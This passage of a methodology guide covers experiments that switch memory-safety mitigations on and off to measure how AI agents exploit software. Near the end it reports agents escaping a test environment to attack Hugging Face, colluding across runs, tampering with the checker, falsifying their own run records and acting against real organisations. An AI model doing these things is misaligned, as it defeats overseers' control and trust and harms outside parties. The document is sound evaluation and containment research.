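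A rule that leaves out a factor can hide interactions. The course notes *Fractional factorial designs* describe a half fraction with 16 configurations for an experiment on springs, whose rule uses only four of the five factors. If an experimenter left NX out of the rule in this way, the experiment couldn't separate the interaction of ASLR and the canary from that of RELRO and CFI. The first is probably negative and the second probably positive, so they could cancel and both go unnoticed. SAS recommends the stronger kind of design, which keeps all main effects and pairwise interactions separate, whenever resources allow. With five toggles, the stronger design also needs only 16 configurations.

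The half fraction is a reasonable choice for later bugs, once a full factorial on the first bug has shown that the higher-order interactions are small. An experimenter who distrusts the 16 results can run the other 16 configurations afterwards. If the agent has become slightly better or worse between the two halves, by the same amount in every configuration, only the estimate of the five-way interaction will be wrong, because every other comparison is balanced within each half.

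### What each toggle changes besides the protection

Ideally, a toggle would change only the protection, but most of the five also have side effects. An experiment can sometimes correct for this by keeping the side effect present whether the protection is on or off.

| Toggle | Where to set it | Levels | What else changes | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NX | Linker marks the stack; kernel and processor enforce the mark | Executable stack or not | Little | Change only the marking |
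| ASLR with PIE | Kernel for ASLR; compiler and linker for PIE | No ASLR; ASLR with a fixed program; ASLR with PIE | PIE changes the machine code | Use the PIE build in both states and switch only ASLR |
| Stack canary | Compiler | None, or one of three degrees of coverage | Layout of the stack | Not fully possible |
| Full RELRO | Linker; the loader applies it | None, partial, full | When the loader fills in addresses | Use immediate binding in both states |
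| CFI | Compiler and linker | Seven separate checks | Optimisation of the whole program | Use link-time optimisation in both states |

If CFI is counted as either on or off, the levels in the table give 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 configurations. To get back to 32, the experimenter picks two levels per toggle, normally "off" and the strongest level in common use, and reports which ones.

All builds should use the same version of the same compiler, which has to be Clang if the experiment uses Clang's CFI. Each build should set every option explicitly, including the ones that turn a protection off. OpenSSF notes that defaults differ between Linux distributions, so a build that leaves out the canary option may still contain canaries. The experiment should also avoid settings that control several protections together. According to CentOS documentation, removing the "hardened build" setting turns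 off both PIE and immediate binding, so toggling it would measure two protections at once.

#### NX

"NX off" covers much less on Linux than it used to. Cook (2020), in *x86/elf*, changed how the kernel treats programs that carry no stack marking. These are the current rules on processors that support NX:

| Marking in the program | 64-bit x86 program | 32-bit x86 program |
|---|---|---|
| Stack not executable | No data executable | No data executable |
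| Stack executable | Only the stack executable | Only the stack executable |
| No marking | No data executable | Nearly all readable memory executable |

Before this change, which OpenSSF dates to kernel 5.8, leaving out the marking on a 64-bit program made other data executable as well as the stack. Now the experimenter must explicitly request an executable stack, and even then the heap stays non-executable. For a heap bug, the toggle may make no difference unless the attacker can also get input onto the stack. An experimenter who reports that "NX had no effect" on a use-after-free should say that the toggle covered only the stack. Switching to a 32-bit program would restore the older behavior but also weaken ASLR.

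A library can make the stack executable even in a configuration meant to have NX on. According to the patch letter *Improve executable stack handling*, the loader still does this if the program or any library linked to it requires an executable stack. Libraries loaded while the program is running can no longer trigger this change. Since version 2.41 of the GNU C Library, they fail to load if they require an executable stack and the stack is not already executable. In the forum thread *Fortran and executable stack*, a user describes a Fortran library that worked when linked normally but stopped with an error when Python loaded it. In the experiment, a target with such a plug-in could fail whenever NX is on, and a careless scorer would count that as a successful defence.

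#### ASLR and PIE

PIE matters only when ASLR is on, because without ASLR even a position-independent program loads at a predictable address. The cleanest comparison runs the same PIE program with ASLR on and off, changing only the kernel setting so that the machine code stays identical. This measures the effect of randomizing addresses, not of compiling with PIE.

The kernel setting has three values, which Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* lists as off, partial and full. Only the full setting also randomises the heap. Sysctl Explorer's *randomize_va_space*, a copy of the kernel's own description, confirms that the partial setting already randomises where a PIE program's code is loaded. The partial and full settings may be almost equivalent for a stack bug, but they may not be for a heap bug.

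The ASLR setting applies to the whole system, and containers on one machine share a kernel, so configurations with and without ASLR need separate virtual machines unless the experimenter disables it for individual processes.

How the target starts is just as important. According to the documentation of PaX, the project that produced the original Linux design for ASLR, a server that copies itself for each connection keeps the same memory layout in every copy, while one that starts afresh each time gets a new layout. A fixed layout lets an attacker learn from failed guesses. Experimenters should therefore start the target the same way in every configuration and report which way they used.

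#### Canaries

A canary occupies space in the stack frame, the part of the stack that belongs to one function call, so it moves whatever lies beyond it. The compiler may also rearrange local variables, as ProPolice did in the RIPE tests. Switching the canary on or off therefore changes both the check and the stack layout, and the experimenter can't entirely separate their effects.

Stack canaries have three levels of coverage. The basic level adds them only to functions with a character array above a certain size, the middle level covers more functions, and the last covers all of them. OpenSSF recommends the middle level as a balance between coverage and speed. If the vulnerable function doesn't meet the chosen level's conditions, it has no canary even in the "on" build, so the experiment can't measure the canary's effect.

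#### RELRO

Full RELRO makes the Global Offset Table read-only, but it also requires immediate binding, which fills in the table at start-up. With lazy binding, an entry doesn't contain the library function's real address until the program first uses it, so an attacker who can read the table learns less. If both the "on" and "off" builds use immediate binding, they differ only in the read-only permission. The "off" build then differs slightly from a typical old program, which is acceptable for a clean comparison.

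The GNU loader applies RELRO to each library separately, so OpenSSF's further claim that loading a single library without RELRO disables it for the whole application seems too strong. The experimenter can check this in the memory map of the running process, which shows which tables are writable.

#### CFI

All of Clang's CFI schemes, except one designed for kernels and similar low-level software, require link-time optimisation, which optimises the program as a whole instead of file by file. This can merge functions, remove code and move data. The control builds need link-time optimisation too, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether the agent struggled with the CFI checks or with the rearranged program. This difference between builds is easy to miss. For example, the build system for the emulator QEMU turns on link-time optimisation automatically when a developer selects CFI,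 according to QEMU's documentation.

Several of the checks also need a setting that hides a program's C++ classes from other libraries, which should be the same in both states. Even then, pointers in memory will have different values, because Clang checks indirect calls by replacing the addresses of functions with addresses in a table of approved destinations. Clang can also report a violation and let the program continue, which is useful for debugging but would make CFI look useless in the experiment, so the builds should keep the default of aborting.

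#### Libraries and shadow stacks

Canaries and CFI protect only code compiled with them. Most programs use a C library that the distribution has already compiled with its own settings. The bare configuration therefore still contains some protections, and the full one leaves some code unprotected, as in Heelan's experiment, where CFI covered only the interpreter. The experimenter can either rebuild the libraries for each configuration or use the same build throughout and list its protections. The second option is easier and closer to how people run software.

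Linking libraries directly into the program would extend CFI to them if they were built to support it. But it would also remove most of the table entries that RELRO protects, so switching RELRO on or off would make much less difference.

Adding a shadow stack as a sixth toggle would double the matrix to 64 configurations. On Intel processors, a program file can be marked as compatible with shadow stacks, but according to the Linux kernel's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, the kernel doesn't act on that mark, and the loader has to enable the feature. A program can therefore be marked as compatible and still run without a shadow stack. The usual compiler option covers both the shadow stack and a separate hardware check on indirect jumps, so the experimenter should select only the protection for returns.

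### Configurations that duplicate or contradict each other

Treating PIE and ASLR as separate toggles gives 64 configurations. The 16 with PIE on and ASLR off are nearly the same for the attacker as the 16 with both off. Combining PIE and ASLR into one setting with three levels (both off, ASLR only, both on) reduces the total to 48, and dropping the ASLR-only level reduces it to 32.

A program with CFI but without NX still runs, and the agent can attack it, but the original design for CFI assumes NX, so the result shows how CFI performs outside the conditions it was designed for. Eight of the 32 configurations have this combination. In a full factorial, the experimenter can run them anyway and report averages with and without them. Leaving them out is a bigger problem in a half fraction, because it removes four of the 16 configurations, and the other 12 success rates are too few to determine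 the overall average, five main effects and nine remaining pairwise interactions.

A toggle may also be irrelevant to the bug, as a stack canary is to most heap bugs. Dropping it halves the matrix, but one pair of configurations that differ only in this toggle is worth keeping, because the agent should do equally well on both. If it doesn't, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the two builds differ in some other way that the experimenter has overlooked.

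Sometimes a configuration breaks the program. The program may need an executable stack, or a CFI check may abort it during normal use, as happened with Bento4. Such a configuration has no success rate, so the experimenter should not record it as 0%. If the experimenter can't repair the program, it's usually better to drop the toggle than to leave empty cells in the matrix.

### ExploitGym's settings as an example

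ExploitGym shows how these choices look in practice. The published description gives the mechanism behind each toggle:

| Domain | Protection | How Wang and colleagues switch it | Same program file in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace | ASLR | Operating-system setting | Yes |
| Userspace | PIE | Recompiling | No |
| Userspace | Stack canary | Recompiling | No |
| V8 | ASLR | Operating-system setting | Yes |
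| V8 | Heap sandbox | Build option | No |
| Linux kernel | KASLR | Boot parameter | Yes |
| Linux kernel | User namespaces | Kernel setting at run time | Yes |

The kernel domain isolates the effect of the mitigations best, because all four combinations use the same kernel file. In userspace, ASLR and PIE are switched together, so the on and off states differ in machine code as well as in randomisation. Switching the V8 sandbox has a larger, unavoidable side effect, because the sandbox changes how the engine stores pointers.

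Wang and colleagues name the basic compiler option for canaries. If they used exactly that option, some vulnerable functions may not have received a canary, and the benchmark would then understate the stronger option's effect. They list no userspace settings for NX, RELRO or CFI. Those presumably stayed at the build tools' defaults, so "all off" in ExploitGym means only that the listed toggles were off.

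Some of Wang and colleagues' other decisions are worth copying. They rebuilt the userspace programs without the original sanitizers, debugging checks that stop a program at its first memory error, because no exploit could have got past that point with them on. They limited the V8 bugs to reports filed after 2024, once the heap sandbox was on by default, so that switching it on would test the protection as Google intended it. They also removed functions from V8's test program that would have let an agent read files without exploiting anything.

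### Checks before the first agent run

A mistake in the matrix can look like a finding. If the compiler never added a canary to the vulnerable function, the agent will do equally well with canaries "on" and "off", and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that canaries don't work. The following checks for such mistakes take very little time and compute compared with agent runs.

Each configuration is worth building twice, because any difference between the two builds means something other than the toggles is varying. Lee and Brumley fix the base system, the packages and all of V8's dependencies to particular versions or dates, so that anyone who rebuilds an environment later gets the same components. This also matters for testing future models on the same targets.

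Inspecting the program file shows whether the program is position-independent, how it marks the stack, and whether it has RELRO with immediate binding. For canaries and CFI, the experimenter has to look at the vulnerable function and the calls an attacker is likely to use. A tool that reports only that the program contains canaries somewhere doesn't show whether the vulnerable function has one.

Experimenters should inspect the running process inside the environment that the agent will attack. The memory map shows which regions are writable or executable. Its addresses should change when the target restarts if ASLR is on, and stay the same if it is off. Inspecting the running process is also the only reliable way to see whether a library has made the stack executable or whether a shadow stack is active.

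**Every build needs a check that the bug still triggers.** A different memory layout can make an overflow land in unused space, and compiler optimisation can remove the faulty code. Lee and Brumley run the same input on a vulnerable and a fixed build and compare the results. The experimenter can do this for all 32 configurations by building a fixed version of each. Some bugs corrupt memory without causing a crash, and for those a debugger can show whether the faulty write takes place.

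**Run reference exploits that should fail in known places.** Besides the strong private exploit that works on every configuration, the experimenters need some weak ones, each with requirements that particular protections deny. Before running them, they write down where each should work:

| What the reference exploit depends on | Protections that must be off | Configurations where it should work |
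|---|---|---|
| Its own code on the stack, a known address and an overwritten return address | NX, ASLR, canary | 4 of 32 |
| Existing code at a known address and an overwritten return address | ASLR, canary | 8 of 32 |
| Existing code at a known address and a writable library table | ASLR, RELRO | 8 of 32 |
| Existing code at a known address and a function pointer of the wrong type | ASLR, CFI | 8 of 32 |

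One bug will rarely support all four, so the experimenter may need small test programs for the rest, built with the same options. Where ASLR is off, the experimenter needs to adjust each exploit's addresses and distances to each build, or a harmless change in layout will look like a working defence. Each exploit should also run several times, because an attack on a randomised target occasionally succeeds by luck.

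An exploit that works in a configuration where it should fail suggests that a protection isn't active, while one that fails where it should work suggests an unintended side effect, such as a library that behaves differently in that build. The experimenter has to find the cause of either result before starting any agent.

ExploitGym couldn't apply this last check throughout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a working exploit for some tasks because exploits are so difficult to write. That is understandable with 898 bugs, but an experiment on one bug, or on ten, should apply the check throughout.

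## Running the agents and scoring their attempts

Once the builds have passed their checks, the protections should be the only planned difference between runs. If the agent gets more time or a different prompt on some configurations, the experimenter can't tell what caused a difference in success.

### What stays the same

Every configuration should use the same model, reasoning setting, tools, source code, bug-triggering input, computing power and budget. It should also use the same agent software, which is the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Only the compiled target, its runtime settings and the agent's own copy of both should change. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so it is best to choose a dated version and use it for every run.

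The software used to run a model can greatly affect its results and cost. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside V8's heap sandbox for 13 of the 41 bugs when Lee and Brumley ran it with their own simple software, and for 20 when they used OpenAI's Codex program. The average cost per run fell from $51 to $10 with Codex.

Lee and Brumley also tried automatically reminding the model to continue if it stopped early, to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, and to consolidate its work once it had used three quarters of its budget. GPT-5.5's count rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures cut short about three times as many of Gemini's runs. Reminders are a poor fit for an experiment that switches protections on and off, because an agent probably gets stuck more often on a hardened build and so would get more help there.

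Prompt differences are easy to overlook. Cheng and colleagues write that all the models in ExploitGym had identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. If the experimenter saves the exact prompt of every run, other researchers can check for such differences.

### Telling the agent which protections are on

It is usually better to tell the agent which protections are on than to leave it to find out. An attacker with a copy of the program can read most of the settings from the file with ordinary tools, so withholding them mostly adds a small extra step. Withholding them may also distort the results for the configuration with no protections, because an agent that assumes modern defaults could use much of its budget preparing for protections that aren't there. Wang and colleagues in effect tell their agents, since they supply the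 build settings and the script that launches the target.

The choice has to be the same in every configuration. If the prompt mentions ASLR only when ASLR is on, the mention might remind the agent of a known weakness, or lead it to give up or refuse, and the experimenter would mistake that effect for the effect of ASLR itself. A fixed list of all five protections, each marked on or off, keeps the wording almost identical. To measure how much the information matters, experimenters can run the bare and full configurations both with and without the list.

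### Random order and fresh environments

If the experimenter runs the bare configuration on Monday and the full one on Friday, a slow day at the model's provider can look like the effect of a protection. It is safer to work in rounds, each containing one run of every configuration in a new random order. Drift in the model or the provider then affects all configurations about equally. With 32 configurations, the 480 runs assumed earlier make 15 rounds.

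Every run also needs a new copy of the whole environment, without files, notes or saved memory from earlier runs. When Fujiwara and colleagues gave two agents the logs of their own failed attempts at eight of the hardest problems, success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. If similar information carried over from one configuration to the next, the later configurations would look much easier to exploit than they are.

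Agents can also leave things behind on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left accounts, files and instructions on a public website during a security test. Agents in later runs found and used them.

### Time, tokens or turns

A budget can limit time, tokens, money or turns. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow, and that a cost limit penalises models that reason at length or have expensive tokens.

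In their data, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, both needed a little over 140 turns on average to reach the faulty code in V8, but GLM-5.1 took about half an hour and Gemini almost four hours. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, many of those Gemini runs would have ended before the agent reached the bug.

This argument is strong for comparing models, but a toggled experiment compares a model with itself, so the token price and usual speed are the same in both conditions. It matters more whether the limit favors some kinds of work over others, because protections change the kind of work an agent has to do.

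| Limit | What it leaves uncounted | Possible distortion between configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How much the model does per minute | Provider delays, and hardened programs that run slightly slower |
| Tokens | How long commands run | Repeated guessing by a script looks almost free |
| Turns | How long the model thinks and how long commands run | Long reasoning and repeated guessing both look cheap |

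A limit on turns or tokens barely restricts guessing against ASLR, because an agent can use one turn and very few tokens to start a script that tries the target thousands of times. Lee and Brumley limit such guessing by stopping every command after 60 seconds. For an experiment that switches mitigations on and off, the best choice is probably a token limit combined with a limit on how long each command can run and a generous limit on total time. Tokens have a price, so the effort per success can also be converted to money. The experimenter should record time and turns as well.

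#### When the budget makes a protection look effective

If an exploit takes an agent 40 minutes and a protection adds another 40, the protection will seem to stop the agent completely under a one-hour limit but to have no effect under a two-hour limit.

Success can depend heavily on the time limit. Fujiwara and colleagues gave Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3) 28 problems from recent hacking contests, allowing up to three one-hour attempts per problem. When they doubled the time per attempt, Claude Code solved 16 problems instead of 11, and Codex solved 23 instead of 16. They write that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers even with extended budgets, but the extra time let Codex solve seven of the 12 problems it had failed.

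The increase isn't due to time alone, because they reran only the unsolved problems, which therefore got extra attempts as well as longer ones. If the rerun again allowed three attempts, an agent with an 11% chance of success per attempt would solve about five of 17 problems, as Claude Code did, without any benefit from the longer limit. To match its result without that benefit, Codex would have needed a chance of about 25% per attempt, which is less plausible for problems it had already failed three times. More time probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

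On QuickJS, the only success in the last setting used 50 million tokens. Under Heelan's normal limit of 30 million, that setting would have counted as unsolved, and many readers would have attributed the failure to the sandbox.

One set of long runs can provide results for several budgets if the agent doesn't pace itself according to the limit. Mythos Preview may have paced itself this way in its six-hour ExploitGym runs. The prompt should state the same limit in every configuration, or in none. Runs that reach the limit without success need special treatment in the analysis, which the next section covers.

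### What counts as success

Experiments usually verify an exploit with a secret, called a flag, that the agent can read only by running code it shouldn't be able to run, because a language model's claim that its exploit worked is not enough. In ExploitGym, the environment generates the flag and stores it where the attacked program has no permission to read it. A small helper program can read it, so the agent has to make the target start the helper. This separation matters for measuring protections because, if the target could read the flag, an agent might obtain it by changing some data, without having to bypass NX or CFI.

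The checker has to be out of the agent's reach, since agents sometimes attack it. In one run of the QuickJS experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to tamper with it.

Experimenters should also decide in advance how reliable an exploit has to be. ASLR may turn an exploit that always works into one that works half the time. ExploitBench runs each submission in three randomised rounds and gives credit only if all three succeed. An exploit that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing, but the agent may resubmit it, and it has about an even chance of passing at least once in five submissions. ASLR therefore looks stronger under a strict rule than under a lenient one. Experimenters can avoid choosing between the two by launching each final exploit, say, 20 times and reporting how often it works.

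#### Did the agent use the intended bug?

Agents often capture the flag through a different bug. These are the ExploitGym results for the three most successful models, with the protections off:

| Model | Flags captured | With the intended bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |

Wang and colleagues report that only 56.7% of GPT-5.5's captured flags came from the intended bug (their counts give 57.1%). In the other cases, the agent had usually found a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided the intended bug was unusable and searched the program for a new one.

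These invented results for one protection show how much switching bugs can distort a comparison:

| Outcome | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Flag captured with the intended bug | 60% | 20% |
| Flag captured with another bug | 20% | 50% |
| No flag | 20% | 30% |

The protection lowers success by only 10 percentage points if every flag counts, because the agent mostly switches to another bug, and by 40 points if only the intended bug counts. Even the 40-point figure may be wrong, because some agents that switched might have succeeded with the intended bug had they kept trying. Depending on how many would have done so in each configuration, the true effect could be anywhere from a 60-point drop to a 10-point rise. The best remedy is to use a program with no other known exploitable bug. If that isn't possible, the experimenter should report all three outcomes and tell the agent,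 in every configuration, that only the intended bug counts.

Wang and colleagues had two AI judges determine which bug each exploit used by reading the exploit and the record of the run. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and mistakenly accepted exploits for unrelated bugs on the other two. When the two judges disagreed on a real result, people decided.

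However, Claude was the only judge for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. It wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the test. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have exploited other bugs, too few to change the overall results.

The first check is easier in a toggled experiment because the experimenter already has a fixed version of every build to run the exploit on. If the exploit still works there, it didn't need the intended bug. If it fails, it probably did, but the fix may also have moved something else the exploit relied on, so a person or an AI judge should examine a sample of these failures.

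### Refusals and early surrender

Some runs fail for reasons that have little to do with the protections. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused to continue 36 times for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 did so 23 times, even though the researchers had used special access programmes to turn off the providers' safety filters where these existed. With OpenAI's default filters on, none of GPT-5.5's attempts reached exploitation, and the filters blocked 88% of them before the agent used any tools. An experiment run through an ordinary account might therefore measure mainly the effect of the filter.

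Wang and colleagues found that other agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early after judging a bug impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15.

Refusals and runs where the agent gives up should each have their own category in the results, alongside successes, technical failures and runs that used up the budget. A refusal reflects the model's training and perhaps the wording of the prompt, so it isn't evidence of whether the protection works. Giving up can be a real effect of a protection, if the agent examines a hardened program and decides it has no chance. But an attacker could tell the agent to keep going, so this effect may not last.

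Leaving these runs out of the comparison can create a new bias. If an agent gives up mainly on the hardest configurations, dropping those runs raises its measured success rate there. The safer main figure is successes as a share of all runs started, with a second figure that leaves out refusals. If the two lead to different conclusions about a protection, the experimenter needs to find out why the agent refuses more often in some configurations. The same goes for runs that break the rules. Fujiwara and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent looked up published solutions, which is reasonable on a single configuration, but agents may cheat more when protections are on, and discarding those runs would then skew the comparison.

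### Scoring the steps in between

If the experimenter scores only finished exploits, a run that ends one step short counts the same as a run that never found the bug. ExploitBench also scores the steps in between, using 16 capabilities that Lee and Brumley call flags and group into five tiers. An agent earns each of these flags by demonstrating the capability, unlike the secret that ExploitGym calls a flag.

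| Tier | Flags | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the bug | 2 | Its input runs the faulty function and the faulty lines |
| Triggering the bug | 3 | The vulnerable program misbehaves in ways the fixed one doesn't |
| Primitives inside the heap sandbox | 4 | It can locate and forge objects, and read and write within the sandbox |
| General primitives | 5 | It can find three kinds of hidden address, and read and write anywhere in the process |
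| Control | 2 | It can redirect the processor, and run its own code |

The three address flags, one each for the program itself, the C library and the stack, are the most useful for studying ASLR. The agent earns each one by submitting an address, which the checker confirms is in that region. Most of the other checks also use fresh random values, so the agent can't pass by printing the answer it expects.

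Fujiwara and colleagues scored stages by hand. Two experienced specialists read the logs of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent had completed. The table shows how many of the 28 problems reached each stage in at least one attempt.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a test input | 26 | 26 |
| Obtained a randomised address | 15 | 18 |
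| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the problem | 11 | 16 |

The largest drop comes at the address stage. Claude Code obtained an address in only four of the 17 problems it failed, and Codex in two of the 12 it failed.

ASLR and PIE may not be the only cause of this drop. In one heap problem, triggering the bug damaged the records the program uses to manage its memory. Claude Code's later attempts to obtain an address all failed because of this damage, and it kept retrying without recognising the cause. The run still counts as a failure at the address stage. Only a run with ASLR off could show whether the damage would have stopped the agent anyway.

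Stages don't always come in a fixed order either, and an agent may lack a flag because it didn't need that stage. Codex built a primitive in 19 problems but obtained an address in only 18, so at least once it completed the later stage without the earlier one. In a run that Lee and Brumley describe, Mythos Preview built several primitives in V8 before it first crashed the engine.

#### Combining stages with toggles

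Stage scores are much more informative when the experimenter has them both with the mitigation on and with it off. If ASLR hinders the agent, runs with and without it should find and trigger the bug equally often and differ only in later stages. An earlier gap suggests an unintended difference between the builds, or chance. Stage scores can also reveal an effect when hardly any run succeeds in either state, because many runs may still reach an exploit primitive.

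The comparison has to use stages that mean the same thing whether the mitigation is on or off. With ASLR off, an agent that already knows every address has no reason to leak one, so it may earn fewer address flags than with ASLR on. The next stage, such as building a general primitive, is a fairer measure.

The scoring method can also affect how well the agent performs. ExploitBench describes the flags to the agent, lets it submit work any number of times, and tells it which flags it has earned. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that dividing the work into explicit goals would help agents that try to skip a stage. If they are right, showing the flags raises the success rate, perhaps more on hardened builds, where the agent has to complete more stages. To measure how an agent performs unaided, experimenters can hide the flags and score its saved work afterwards.

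### Containing the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through the same service. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

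Impossible tasks were part of the cause. According to an estimate in METR's report, 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited through the intended bug, and agents given these tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. This is a particular danger in experiments that switch mitigations on and off, because a target that is easy to exploit with every mitigation off may be impossible with them all on. Having a working reference exploit for every configuration therefore makes the experiment safer as well as easier to interpret.

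In the same incident, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its secret flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without exploiting anything. OpenAI had not turned on the check for the intended bug, so those answers would have counted. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they tried to falsify the records of their own runs. METR found false tool outputs in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. Flags should be random and new for each run, and the scorer and authoritative logs should be on a machine that the agents can't reach.

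Blocking direct connections is not enough to keep agents off the internet. The safest environment already contains every tool the agent needs and shares no service with other runs, not even a package store. It should hold no passwords or keys that work elsewhere. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own test and found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now says evaluators should have to justify any internet access, and should watch runs live and be able to block actions that go beyond the task.

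Isolation also matters for the statistics. If agents can exchange messages, one discovery may produce dozens of successes, so the experimenter can no longer treat the runs as independent.

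## How many runs are needed and how to analyse them

After scoring, each configuration has a count, such as seven successes in ten runs. A protection's marginal difficulty depends on the agent's true success rates, meaning the fraction of attempts that would succeed in each configuration over a very large number of runs. A few runs give only a rough estimate of these rates.

### What a small count can show

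A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the count. The method used to calculate it should give a range that contains the true rate in 95% of experiments. The most common formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. The next table compares this formula with two alternatives.

| Successes | Common formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
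|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 4 | −17% to 67% | 5% to 70% | 1% to 81% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

The common formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a negative lower limit for one success in four runs, which is impossible for a rate, and an interval of zero width for zero or ten successes in ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and the two are almost the same for ten runs. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary, but it is a safe choice for a single configuration because a 95% exact interval contains the true rate at least 95%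 of the time.

Heelan's four runs on the last QuickJS setting produced one success, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 81% (exact 95% interval). Opus 4.5 failed all ten runs on the setting without fixed distances, but its true success rate there could still be as high as 31% by the same method.

Two configurations that both score ten out of ten may still differ, since a standard interval for the difference runs from −28 to +28 percentage points. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests calling two results equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. Two perfect scores from ten runs each would pass, so the rule works poorly for small experiments. To show that a protection has no important effect, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance,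 such as 10 points, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time in both configurations, this takes about 190 runs of each.

### Runs for one comparison

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed on each configuration is about

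n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 30%, the formula gives 93 runs per configuration. The table adds other cases, with costs calculated at $30 per run, which is what Heelan paid for a run that used its full budget. Wijayadi and colleagues report a similar average cost of $28 per task for GPT-5.6.

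| True success rates | Runs on each configuration | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 | $600 |
| 80% and 40% | 23 | $1,380 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | $3,720 |
| 50% and 30% | 93 | $5,580 |
| 95% and 85% | 141 | $8,460 |
| 50% and 40% | 388 | $23,280 |

The formula is an approximation, and the smallest experiments need a few more runs than it gives. Ten runs per configuration are roughly enough to detect the effect of a protection that nearly stops the agent, but they would detect a drop in the agent's success rate from 50% to 30% only about one time in seven.

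Making the model less random does not remove the need for repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The score still varied between runs at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of next token least random. One model also solved only 20% of the tasks at that setting, instead of 31%, so an experiment at temperature zero may measure a weaker attacker.

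### Sharing runs among five protections

Testing five protections in five separate pairs of configurations, with 93 runs on each, would take 930 runs and cost $27,900. A full factorial design needs about a fifth as many runs, because every run counts towards all five main effects. Six runs in each of the 32 configurations make 192 in total, 96 with any given protection on and 96 with it off. That is enough to detect an average drop from 50% to 30% for each of the five, and it costs about $5,800 for one bug and one model.

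The saving in runs applies only to average effects. Three successes in the six runs on a single configuration are consistent with any true success rate from 12% to 88%, so the experiment gives little information about the effect of ASLR when only NX is on. Estimating that effect still takes about 93 runs on each of the two configurations.

Interactions are also expensive. If v is the variance of a single run's result and N is the total number of runs, a main effect compares two averages of N/2 runs, and its variance is 4v/N. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages of N/4 runs, and its variance is 16v/N. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is therefore twice as large. To detect an interaction as large as the main effect, the experimenter needs four times as many runs:

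| Effect to detect | Runs per configuration | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 20 points | 6 | 192 | $5,760 |
| Interaction of 40 points | 6 | 192 | $5,760 |
| Interaction of 20 points | 24 | 768 | $23,040 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 96 | 3,072 | $92,160 |

Some software for factorial designs reports half the interaction as defined here, with half the standard error. This makes the interaction look as precisely estimated as a main effect, but doesn't change the number of runs needed to detect it.

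Six runs per configuration would be enough to detect the 40-point interaction in the earlier invented example of NX and ASLR, but not a much weaker one. Interactions are still worth looking for because they are common in agent experiments. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) crossed five features of an agent's set-up on scientific tasks, giving 432 configurations per task. More time helped only if the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model. About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeat runs of the same configuration, so they would have learned little from one run of each.

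### More runs or more bugs

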